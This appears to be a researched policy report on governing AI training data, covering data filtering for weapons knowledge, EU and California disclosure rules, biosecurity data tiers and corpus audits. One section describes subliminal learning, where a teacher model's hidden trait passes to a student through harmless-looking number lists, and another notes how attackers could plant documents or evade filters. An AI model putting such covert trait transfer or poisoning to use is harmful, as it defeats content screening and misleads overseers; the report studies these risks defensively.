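*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) reports that researchers at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Filtering did not reduce the model's useful capabilities. It lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, so most of the harmful knowledge remained. On a test where guessing gives 25%, for example, a reduction of that size would lower a score of 55% to about 45%.

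Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. More than half of what it removes is therefore harmless, and much of that is probably ordinary biology.

Shilov and colleagues also studied missed documents, by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep them from learning Spanish. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a few Spanish stories got through. Their alternative sends what the model learns from labelled Spanish text into a small, separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. Unlabelled Spanish text tended to update the same parameters, so the method tolerated missed documents better than filtering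 did. In a larger test, which removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method slowed learning of everything else by about 6%.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, were more optimistic about imperfect filters. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They hid individual medical tokens instead of deleting whole documents. A token filter can hide a single paragraph on insulin doses in a nurse's memoir, whereas a document filter has to keep or discard the whole book.

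Hiding tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering out documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered one. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

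They found that a poor classifier could still work if they set it to flag more text and used more computing power for training. This partly reconciles their result with Shilov and colleagues' finding. A developer can miss fewer documents by accepting more false alarms, and each false alarm removes less harmless text when the filter works on tokens. These models are all much smaller than frontier models, though, and a larger model may learn more from each passage that the filter misses.

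The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. That makes sense, because text about virology is fairly easy to recognise, while a model could learn to deceive from novels, court reports or card-game manuals.

Developers' practices are uneven. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's November report, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from pretraining data, but leaves detecting individual harms to future work. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, since filters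 are easy to share and no developer gains from having that material in its corpus.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Every filter described so far looks for a problem in the text. Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that this can fail even when a person could read every word. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the original 2025 experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

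The number lists don't mention animals, so no filter for unwanted topics would flag them. But the instruction to love cats slightly changes which digits the teacher model generates, and a student model that learns to imitate those digits can pick up some of the preference for cats.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. It appeared only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the student's opening instructions. In one set of tests, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions were the same as in training, and in 12.9% when the researchers left them out.

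Accidental transfer of this kind is therefore probably not a major risk for developers who train all of a model's parameters. The risk is less clear for commercial fine-tuning services, because the original experiment found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models and OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them.

Even so, the experiment clearly shows that provenance can reveal a problem that content screening can't detect. The numbers look harmless to any reader, but a record that a particular model wrote them while instructed to love cats would expose the problem at once. The record has to include the teacher's exact version and instructions, not just the dataset's name. This matters in practice because other language models wrote most of the answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

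If nobody knows that a teacher has an unwanted trait, the record won't show a problem. Once someone discovers the trait, the developer can use the record to trace the affected datasets and models, as with planted text. The record also makes a remedy possible because it identifies the teacher. Nief and colleagues cite research showing that the trait passes through the digits on which teacher and student would make different predictions, and that leaving those digits out of training eliminates the effect. To find them, a developer has to compare the student with the teacher.

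## Dataset descriptions required by law for health data and for AI

A record of which model wrote a set of fine-tuning examples helps the developer that keeps it, but outsiders benefit only if the developer publishes a description of the data. EU law has required developers to publish such a description for new models since August 2025. Another EU law will require hospitals and other holders of health data to describe their datasets. Under that law, a public body will be able to ask for the evidence behind a description, and approved researchers will see the data itself.

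### Datasheets and Healthsheet

Structured dataset descriptions began as a voluntary practice. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet giving its operating limits and test results. Their questions for dataset builders cover why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses suit it and who will maintain it. They hoped the questions would make builders think about their choices, so they did not want software to fill in the answers.

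*Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) adapted the questions for medicine. The team worked through three public datasets: hospital records, clinical trial data and results from smartphone tests. The adapted questions cover details such as which devices took the measurements. This matters for glucose results because home meters are less accurate than laboratory analysers. The researchers interviewed for the project saw the form as a way to find a dataset's weaknesses, but few people used such forms consistently. Nobody has to check the answers, and LAION-5B contained links to illegal images even though it had a datasheet.

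### What holders of health data will have to describe

The European Health Data Space is a 2025 EU regulation on access to health records. Part of it covers "secondary use", meaning uses other than treating the patient, including research and training AI systems. Each country must designate at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use the data.

Suppose a Belgian hospital holds ten years of glucose results. Under the regulation, it must send the access body a description of the dataset's source, scope, main characteristics and conditions of access. It must also check at least once a year that the description is still accurate. The access body publishes the description in a national catalogue, and the Commission links the national catalogues into one for the whole EU.

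Some datasets will also carry a data quality and utility label, which is compulsory if public funding supported the collection. The label covers the documentation, including provenance, and technical qualities such as completeness and accuracy. It also covers how well the data represents the population, how long access takes, and what the holder has merged or added. For the Ghent lung cancer data, an accurate label would show that smoking status was missing.

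The hospital must give the access body enough documentation to verify the label. If the body suspects a label is wrong, it must assess the dataset and revoke the label if the data falls short.

A researcher who finds the dataset in the catalogue applies to the access body for a permit. Approved researchers work in a secure processing environment (the regulation's name for a trusted research environment) and may download only non-personal results. They can compare the data with its description, so they would soon notice if a field listed as complete were half empty.

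Almost none of this is in operation yet. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of its general provisions apply only from 26 March 2027, which is also the Commission's deadline for specifying what the descriptions and labels must contain. The duties on secondary use start in March 2029 for most kinds of data, including ordinary health records, and in March 2031 for others, such as genomic and clinical trial data.

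Some countries already have similar national systems. Finland's permit authority, Findata, has handled applications under a national law since 2020. This is reasonable evidence that one country can run a permit system and secure processing, but it is little evidence of whether thousands of hospitals will keep accurate dataset descriptions.

### The AI Act's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The duty covers open models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a compulsory form that covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning:

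| Part of the form | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| General information | Provider, models covered, types of data, a size band for each type, general characteristics |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with a description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Limited details, since the rightsholders already know about the deal |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
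| Scraped data | Names and behaviour of crawlers, collection period, kinds of content, a list of the top domains |
| User data | Types of data and the products they came from |
| Synthetic data | Names of marketed models that generated it, and information about any others |
| Other sources | A description in prose |
| Data processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content |

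The size bands are very broad. For text, developers choose between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band would include both the Common Pile, with about 460 billion distinct tokens, and a corpus 20 times as large. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the top band includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters. Open Future, which had proposed its own template, criticises the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for accepting ranges instead of precise figures.

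The form also doesn't require developers to report proportions, so a developer that licensed one small archive answers "yes" when asked about licensed data, just as one that licensed most of its corpus does.

For scraped pages, developers must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Such a list could cover most of the scraped text, because big sites supply so much of it, but it would almost certainly omit a nurse's six-post blog. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers answer rightsholders who ask about unlisted domains.

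The domain list covers only scraping by the developer or on its behalf. A developer that got the nurse's blog from Common Crawl's archive can instead name Common Crawl as a public dataset.

Descriptions can also be incomplete when one company builds on another's model, because the second company describes only the data it added. Readers then have to find the original model's summary, which may not exist yet. Developers have until August 2027 to describe models that were on the EU market before August 2025, and they are allowed to omit information if they explain why it is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

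### Which developers have published summaries

Reports from different months disagree because most large developers published late. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found only brief statements about the data behind new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. In January 2026, researchers found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. By July, Maynard had found summaries from Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. xAI then published one for Grok 4.5, as Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

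The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries, including some from Anthropic and Mistral. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by 2 December.

All six of those developers have therefore published at least one summary. So have Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax. The tracker lists no summaries from Moonshot or Alibaba, though Maynard points out that the duty applies only to developers that have placed a model on the EU market.

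Coverage of individual models is much less complete. The lab lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it has found none, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. The latest flagships, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, are not among the 80 or the 46.

The missing summaries may still exist. One document may cover several models if the contents would be identical, and there is no official register to search. The lab found some summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the models' other documentation.

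### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz ran the January search for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), a study presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They assessed the five documents they could find. Four were explicit AI Act summaries. The fifth, a "data summary card" for Microsoft's Phi-4, followed a similar structure but didn't mention the Act.

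The researchers broke the form into 242 items. They scored each item 1 if the answer was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or unusable, then multiplied the score by a weight for the item's importance. Items on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted towards transparency. Items on accessibility and comprehension counted towards usefulness, meaning whether someone could act on the information. The total excluded items that did not apply. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores.

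| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Some of these differences are unreliable. The paper describes the overall score as an average of the section scores, but the published figures don't match that. A simple average would give SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness and Bielik about 83%, which reverses their order. Phi-4 comes last either way. Its document left out whole sections, and the answer to one question about data sources was that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

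A bigger limitation is that the scores mostly measure how well developers filled in the form. Bria did well partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the form requires little information about licensed data. A developer that falsely denied using customer data would avoid the follow-up questions and could get full marks for that part unless the evaluators knew the denial was false.

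Even on this lenient test, the large developers do poorly. In the December tracker, GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C. Grok 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 each have two Cs. Pleias, a small French developer, has two A+ grades.

The lab's August review helps explain the low grades. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires a list. Most named Common Crawl but not the releases they used. That omission is serious because anyone who knew the release could check whether it contained a particular page. Some answers were too vague to commit the developer to anything. Microsoft, for example, stated that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

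### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. They must describe the data sources, give a rough number of data points, and disclose whether the data includes personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic data. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and how they processed it.

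An early version of the bill required "a description", which lawmakers weakened after objections about feasibility and trade secrets. There is no standard form. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare what three developers posted:

- OpenAI published a short document listing public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.
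- Google published a brief statement covering all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube. It discloses that datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information.
- Anthropic's document was the most detailed and attempted to cover every required item, including how it acquired and processed data.

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. For example, a publisher could not tell from Google's statement whether Gemini's developers had used its articles.

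xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to give up trade secrets, in breach of the First and Fifth Amendments to the US Constitution. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". By July xAI had nevertheless published the EU form for Grok 4.5 and answered "yes" to all six kinds of data source. This doesn't settle whether California's requirements would expose secrets, but it suggests that xAI can live with disclosing broad categories.

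### Why developers disclose so little

The most common objection to requiring dataset descriptions is that they would reveal trade secrets, and the Commission partly accepted it. Choosing sources, filters and proportions can take a developer years of experiments, and a rival could easily copy the results. The EU form therefore doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of their data or most details of how they curate it.

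Open Future replies that a properly completed form would reveal no trade secrets, because leading developers all pretrain on much the same public data and their domain lists would be nearly identical. This argument is plausible for web pages, but nobody can test it until developers publish the lists. It is less convincing for fine-tuning data, which may differ much more between developers.

Security is another reason to withhold details about a dataset. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited both competition and safety as reasons for not detailing how the company built the dataset. An attacker who knew which small medical sites a developer relied on would know where to plant documents, and someone who knew the exact terms in a filter could write hazardous text that avoided them. These risks are reasons to withhold particular details, but naming a Common Crawl release would help an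 attacker very little, and developers could show sensitive lists to a regulator in confidence.

Developers also have a legal reason to say as little as possible, because admitting they used a particular archive could invite a copyright or privacy lawsuit. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer might rationally accept a small penalty for poor disclosure to avoid a much larger claim. Open Future suspects that some companies were waiting for someone else to publish first.

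Cost is a weaker excuse. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that well-funded companies should be able to do what small open-source teams have already done. But small teams often have simpler data. Apertus, for example, had fewer parts of the form to complete because it used only public datasets and no crawler of its own.

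### Whether disclosure changes anything

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies behind transparency rules, each of which ignores a gap. The first gap is between a rule's goal and the information the rule requires. They distinguish levels of disclosure, from a written description, to answers about whether a given document is in the data, to a sample or the whole dataset. A description can reveal that a developer trained on personal data, but people who want to know whether the developer used theirs need answers about specific documents. Neither the EU form nor AB 2013 requires developers to provide such answers.

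Dataset descriptions are just as inadequate for checking contamination. A developer can describe how it removes test questions, but outsiders need to query the corpus to see how many remain. A domain list would help find planted documents only after someone had identified the site that hosted them. The EU form also requires developers to describe how they remove illegal content, but text can be hazardous without being illegal.

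The second gap is between what the law requires and what regulators enforce. Advocates often compare dataset descriptions to nutrition labels, although a food's vitamin content is much easier to measure than the contents of a secret corpus. Shen and colleagues use the history of nutrition labels as a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

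Enforcement seems to have affected whether developers publish summaries. The number of explicit summaries rose from four in January to 39 in August, as the AI Office gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published the form. Some of the growth is due to new model releases, but the number of Chinese developers with a summary also rose from one to four between August and December.

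The third gap is that accurate information doesn't necessarily improve behaviour. Consumers can't easily choose a model with cleaner data if every leading developer scrapes most of the web, and few would read the summaries anyway. Companies can also respond by disclosing too much. After US law required labels to list sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, since makers faced little risk from over-reporting. Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted material is similar, because it is true of almost any web corpus and doesn't commit the company to anything.

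There is little evidence yet that a published summary has led a developer to remove or replace data. Shen and colleagues think disclosure is more likely to work through journalists, researchers and litigants who can interpret it. The lab's grades are an example, but their effect so far is modest. The Apertus team told the researchers it would use their comments in its next summary, but that summary, for Apertus 1.5, got a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

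Better disclosure could still matter in court. A Hungarian publisher sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of news articles. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that nothing supported the assumption that those articles had been used to train Gemini, and that the questions about training were therefore hypothetical. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but it illustrates why publishers want domain lists, since a list that included the publisher's site would have been some evidence that its articles were used.

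### Who can check a description and correct it

The laws differ most in what happens when a description is wrong.

| | European Health Data Space, once in operation | AI Act | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | The access body, using the holder's documentation, and approved users, who see the data | The AI Office, which may verify that the form is filled in correctly | No agency has this task |
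| Who can demand a correction | The access body | The AI Office | California's attorney general, or a private party who lost money because of the violation, through the courts |
| Consequences | Loss of the label, or a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | Corrective measures, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A court order, or a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation in a public case |

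The AI Office can impose the largest fines, and it can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But it can act against a false summary only if it knows the summary is false. The Commission's notice rules out checking individual works to see whether they were used, and a finished model reveals little about its training data. The office has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and an employee who had seen the corpus might be its best source.

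Technical methods could make checks easier without exposing trade secrets. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its corpus before training, and an inspector could later confirm that the corpus on the developer's servers matched it. Proving that the model learned from that corpus and nothing else is much harder, and Shen and colleagues list it as a problem for further research.

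As written, the health system appears stronger because the people who rely on a dataset's description will also use the data. If the Belgian hospital wrongly listed its glucose results as complete, a researcher could find the gap in an afternoon and report it to the access body, which could require a correction. The nurse, however, could not tell whether a blog missing from a developer's domain list had never been scraped or had been scraped and ranked below the cut-off.

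## Proposals to give AI training data a custodian

N3C can correct a record or turn down a researcher because hospitals and a federal steward have taken responsibility for the data. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for some of the data used to train AI, including new measurements of dangerous viruses, medical datasets, and text in dozens of languages. AI developers already control the corpora they assemble, so it may also be possible to hold them to some of a custodian's duties without creating a new institution.

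### Keeping dangerous virus data in a secure environment

Some AI models learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements much as language models learn from text. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access to the small share of this data that could help a model make a virus more dangerous. More than 100 researchers had endorsed controls of this general kind at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

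The proposal rests partly on experiments with Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data, and the model did poorly on tests involving human viruses. After some of Bloomfield's colleagues fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which COVID-19 variants would escape immunity.

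Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Examples of data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Verified identity, hardware keys, watermarks |
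| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains | Screening of users in advance, in a trusted research environment with further monitoring |

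Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how well altered versions of a potential pandemic virus evade antibodies. The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The researcher could appeal to an independent body. A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists.

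These measurements would probably be BDL-4, so they would go into a trusted research environment. Bloomfield and colleagues name OpenSAFELY and N3C among the examples to follow. A company that wanted to train a model on the antibody data would have to do so on the environment's own processors, using only approved software and with no inbound internet connection.

After training, checkers would look for dangerous sequences, laboratory protocols, advice on enhancing a virus and private information. The parameters of a model trained on highly hazardous data could not leave the environment. For other models, the environment's operators could require safety tests before release and make the developer agree to limits on their use.

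OpenSAFELY and N3C are good evidence that researchers can do useful statistics under these conditions, but weaker evidence that developers can train AI under them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown this approach working for large training runs. Foresight is a closer precedent because its researchers trained it inside NHS England's environment. However, they used only eight graphics processors and never asked to take the model out, so the hardest check, on removing a trained model, remains untested.

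### Arguments for and against controlling virus data

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data is easier to control than computing power or code, because producing it takes money and laboratory expertise while the other two are becoming widely available. They also don't want each developer to decide alone what to leave out of training. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that filtering was effective and selective for protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning. If access to the data needed to undo the filtering were restricted, developers could publish a filtered model's parameters with less worry.

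The most serious objection is that much of the relevant data is already public. The proposal covers only newly created data, which is realistic but leaves the existing data uncontrolled. In the Evo 2 experiment, researchers restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning on viral sequences, and anyone with the same sequences could presumably do the same. New controls would therefore have little effect on BDL-1 data, because large public collections already exist, and more effect on measurements that nobody has made yet.

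Even those measurements may matter less than the proposal assumes. Bloomfield and colleagues think a model needs data on what a virus does, as well as its sequence, to learn the most dangerous skills. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach generalised.

The environment would be expensive because it would need secure computing on the scale AI training requires. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories could comply, and they suggest usage fees to help run it. Other countries with major biology laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, because otherwise researchers could work in countries without them.

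Restrictions also slow science. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already screens requests for human genetic data, and its committees can take months to decide. The guaranteed deadlines and appeals are meant to avoid such delays. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives. This exception seems right, but nobody could recall the data after the outbreak.

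The rules would also have to be much clearer than the current draft. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy for relying on scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, yet they use the same phrase in their own levels to describe what an AI system might learn. They leave the Board to replace it with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Pannu (2025), one of the researchers behind the proposal, asked Congress to have the White House science office formalise such a framework.

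For language models, this approach could protect only a small but important part of the training data. The laboratory that produces this data is its natural custodian because it knows the data is coming and can classify it beforehand. A nurse writing a blog post about glucose tests has no such procedure to follow, and nobody would want one.

### A repository for medical training data

In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services published a plan for a public repository of datasets for training medical AI. Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues (2026) wrote the plan, *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets*, for the department's policy office, but it is not official policy. The repository would hold de-identified health records and synthetic data, mainly for AI that processes clinical language.

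A governance committee that includes patients, clinicians and AI researchers would set the rules, and data stewards would check whether each dataset met them. Data custodians would run storage and security, a narrower job than the title usually implies. The contributing hospital would keep full ownership of its data.

To have a dataset admitted, the hospital would have to supply a data dictionary, a version history, its de-identification method and a statistical assessment of re-identification risk. For synthetic data, the documentation would include the generation method, model design and main settings. This is close to the record needed to trace a trait passed on by a teacher model, although it does not explicitly include the teacher's instructions.

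The hospital would also have to explain how patients consented and how it told them about AI training. It is unclear whether a waiver like N3C's would be enough. If it isn't, the repository could exclude many of the large datasets it was meant to attract.

The committee would decide who could download data. Anyone who completed basic training in responsible data use could get low-risk datasets. More sensitive ones, such as those covering rare diseases, would require a data use agreement that limited the purpose, banned redistribution and set a date by which the user must give up the data. Neither this plan nor its companion report sets rules for releasing models trained on the datasets, which is surprising because it is hard to check what a model like Foresight has memorised.

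The repository would work with hospitals to add new versions, publish a log of updates and audit its own policies every year. Each agreement with a hospital would specify how long the repository could host the data, but the proposal includes no procedure for removing a dataset early because of a privacy failure or a serious error. An open-access dataset would be especially hard to recall. NORC's companion report, *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), notes that open access gives the repository no direct way to track who uses the data or why.

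The plan draws on 34 sources, 24 of them peer-reviewed, along with governance documents from existing data platforms. NORC found the sources in a literature search limited to work since 2020. This is a reasonable way to collect good practices, and some of them, such as MIMIC's, have been in use for years, but nobody has tested the combination. The plan doesn't name a host or estimate the cost, so its "prototype" is a list of recommendations. A pilot with a few hospitals would be needed to find out whether they could meet the requirements.

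### BigScience's network of data hosts

In 2022, Jernite and colleagues at BigScience, the research collaboration behind the multilingual model BLOOM, proposed a more ambitious plan. An international network would govern language data, with binding agreements each time data changed hands. Data hosts in different countries would store text from nearby newspapers, archives and other providers, because a host that shares a provider's language and legal system can handle that provider's requests more easily.

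A central Data Stewardship Organisation would bring together everyone involved, including lawyers and groups representing people affected by the technology. It would offer a standard licence to providers that couldn't afford to write their own, though it would not sign the agreements itself. It would also keep a list of licence types so hosts could tell which restrictions applied when they combined sources.

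The plan also included a way to remove text after release. If the nurse found a private detail from the blog in a host's collection, the host would have to delete it. Developers might have to fetch a fresh copy of the dataset after a fixed period, and their agreement would forbid them from passing copies on. The deletion would then eventually reach every developer, although models already trained on the old copy would be unaffected. This is why Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts to restrict access instead of allowing free downloads. Deletions conflict with researchers' wish to repeat experiments on exactly the same data, and the plan does not fully resolve this.

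BigScience had to train the model before it could fully establish the organisation. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes the project's handling of ROOTS, BLOOM's 1.6-terabyte training corpus, as a partial implementation. The team asked some providers, including the newspaper Le Monde, for explicit permission and kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing. It then decided source by source what it could release. According to *BLOOM*, the public could download 223 of the 498 components, and researchers could apply to help analyse the full corpus. The search tool let outsiders search the corpus and report problems without downloading it.

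Volunteers found 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. But 38% of the corpus came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, partly because the team needed more text to use its computing budget. The other 62% also included code from GitHub and selected websites that the team extracted from Common Crawl, so the share with a real custodian was well below 62%.

BigScience had little time and relied mostly on volunteers, so its results don't show that a network of hosts cannot work. But they are good evidence that the shortage of text with a willing custodian is hard to overcome, even for people who care about the problem. Frontier developers use far more text and have less reason to wait for agreements. BigScience kept only the easier parts of its plan, such as keeping sources separate and offering a search tool.

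### The developer as custodian

An AI developer already does part of a custodian's job, because it holds its own copy of a corpus and controls access to it. It can also log the source of each document, the date of the copy, the version of each filter and the training mixes that used the result. BLOOM's developers tracked their sources with a small fraction of a frontier company's resources, so cost is not a good reason for frontier companies not to try.

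The developer doesn't need to control the web to do any of this, just as N3C's steward doesn't control how a hospital laboratory measures glucose. But the developer usually has nobody to ask about a web page, so it can answer only for how it chose and handled the page.

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* points out that data is easy to copy and that its holders often can't exclude other users. A developer that deletes a hazardous document from its corpus therefore doesn't stop rivals from using it. The paper proposes that companies that sell datasets should also have duties, namely to report on their datasets and check who their customers are. This seems especially practical for fine-tuning data, where the vendor already has a contract with the buyer.

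A bigger problem is that a developer is also the main user of its own corpus. N3C's committee can refuse a researcher's request, but an AI company would have to refuse its own requests, often when a competitor was about to release a better model. The later independent review of projects from the consortium behind Foresight suggests that self-approval tends to be lenient. Calling a developer a custodian therefore adds little unless someone else can check its work.

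### Internal audit

A developer's staff can check the most, because they can see the raw data, the code and the logs. They can count leaked test questions, find documents with no recorded source, confirm that a filter ran on every file, and list the models trained on a withdrawn dataset. They can also do this before training, when errors are easiest to fix.

They cannot find what they don't know how to recognise, such as a planted article with one false claim about a drug. A missing log is hard to reconstruct, and outsiders have to trust the company to report bad news about itself. A separate audit team that reports to the board would help somewhat, but its members would still work for the company.

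### Outside inspection in a secure setting

An outside inspector could be more independent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists several reasons why developers don't allow outside inspection now. An open corpus could expose personal data, copyrighted text and trade secrets, and might reveal that the developer knowingly used illegal material.

OpenSAFELY is one suggested source of ideas, since it lets researchers analyse patients' data without giving them the raw records. In an existing proposal for AI, an inspector would write a query, the developer would approve it, and software would run it on the corpus and return only the authorised result. For example, an inspector could ask how many documents came from a nurse's blog, or how many training examples closely match a benchmark's questions. A child-protection organisation could check a private dataset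 against its list of known abuse images.

This would help regulators check the EU's public summaries, which they have few ways to do now. But if the developer could veto any query, it could block the awkward ones, so a regulator would need to settle disputes. The results would also need output checks, because an inspector who asked enough narrow questions could piece together a private document. Some developers train on data they can't read, for instance because its owners encrypted it, and Reuel and colleagues list auditing such data as an open problem.

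The main limitation is that inspectors can only examine the corpus they are given. A developer could show them a clean one and train the model on another.

### Cryptographic proof of training data

Researchers have proposed ways to prove that a model was trained on a given dataset. In one scheme, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training and records a cryptographic hash of each. The developer also keeps a transcript of the data, code and settings. A verifier takes one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. To protect the developer's secrets, the check could run on a computer cluster that both sides trust.

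Reuel and colleagues describe several obstacles. Training involves some randomness, so repeating it may not give exactly the same parameters. Nobody has built a sufficiently trusted neutral cluster, and the methods don't yet scale to the largest models. One leading protocol requires the developer to show the verifier its data, parameters and code. That protocol also doesn't work when the data isn't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning. Copies of a logic test got into Olmo 3's data at that stage.

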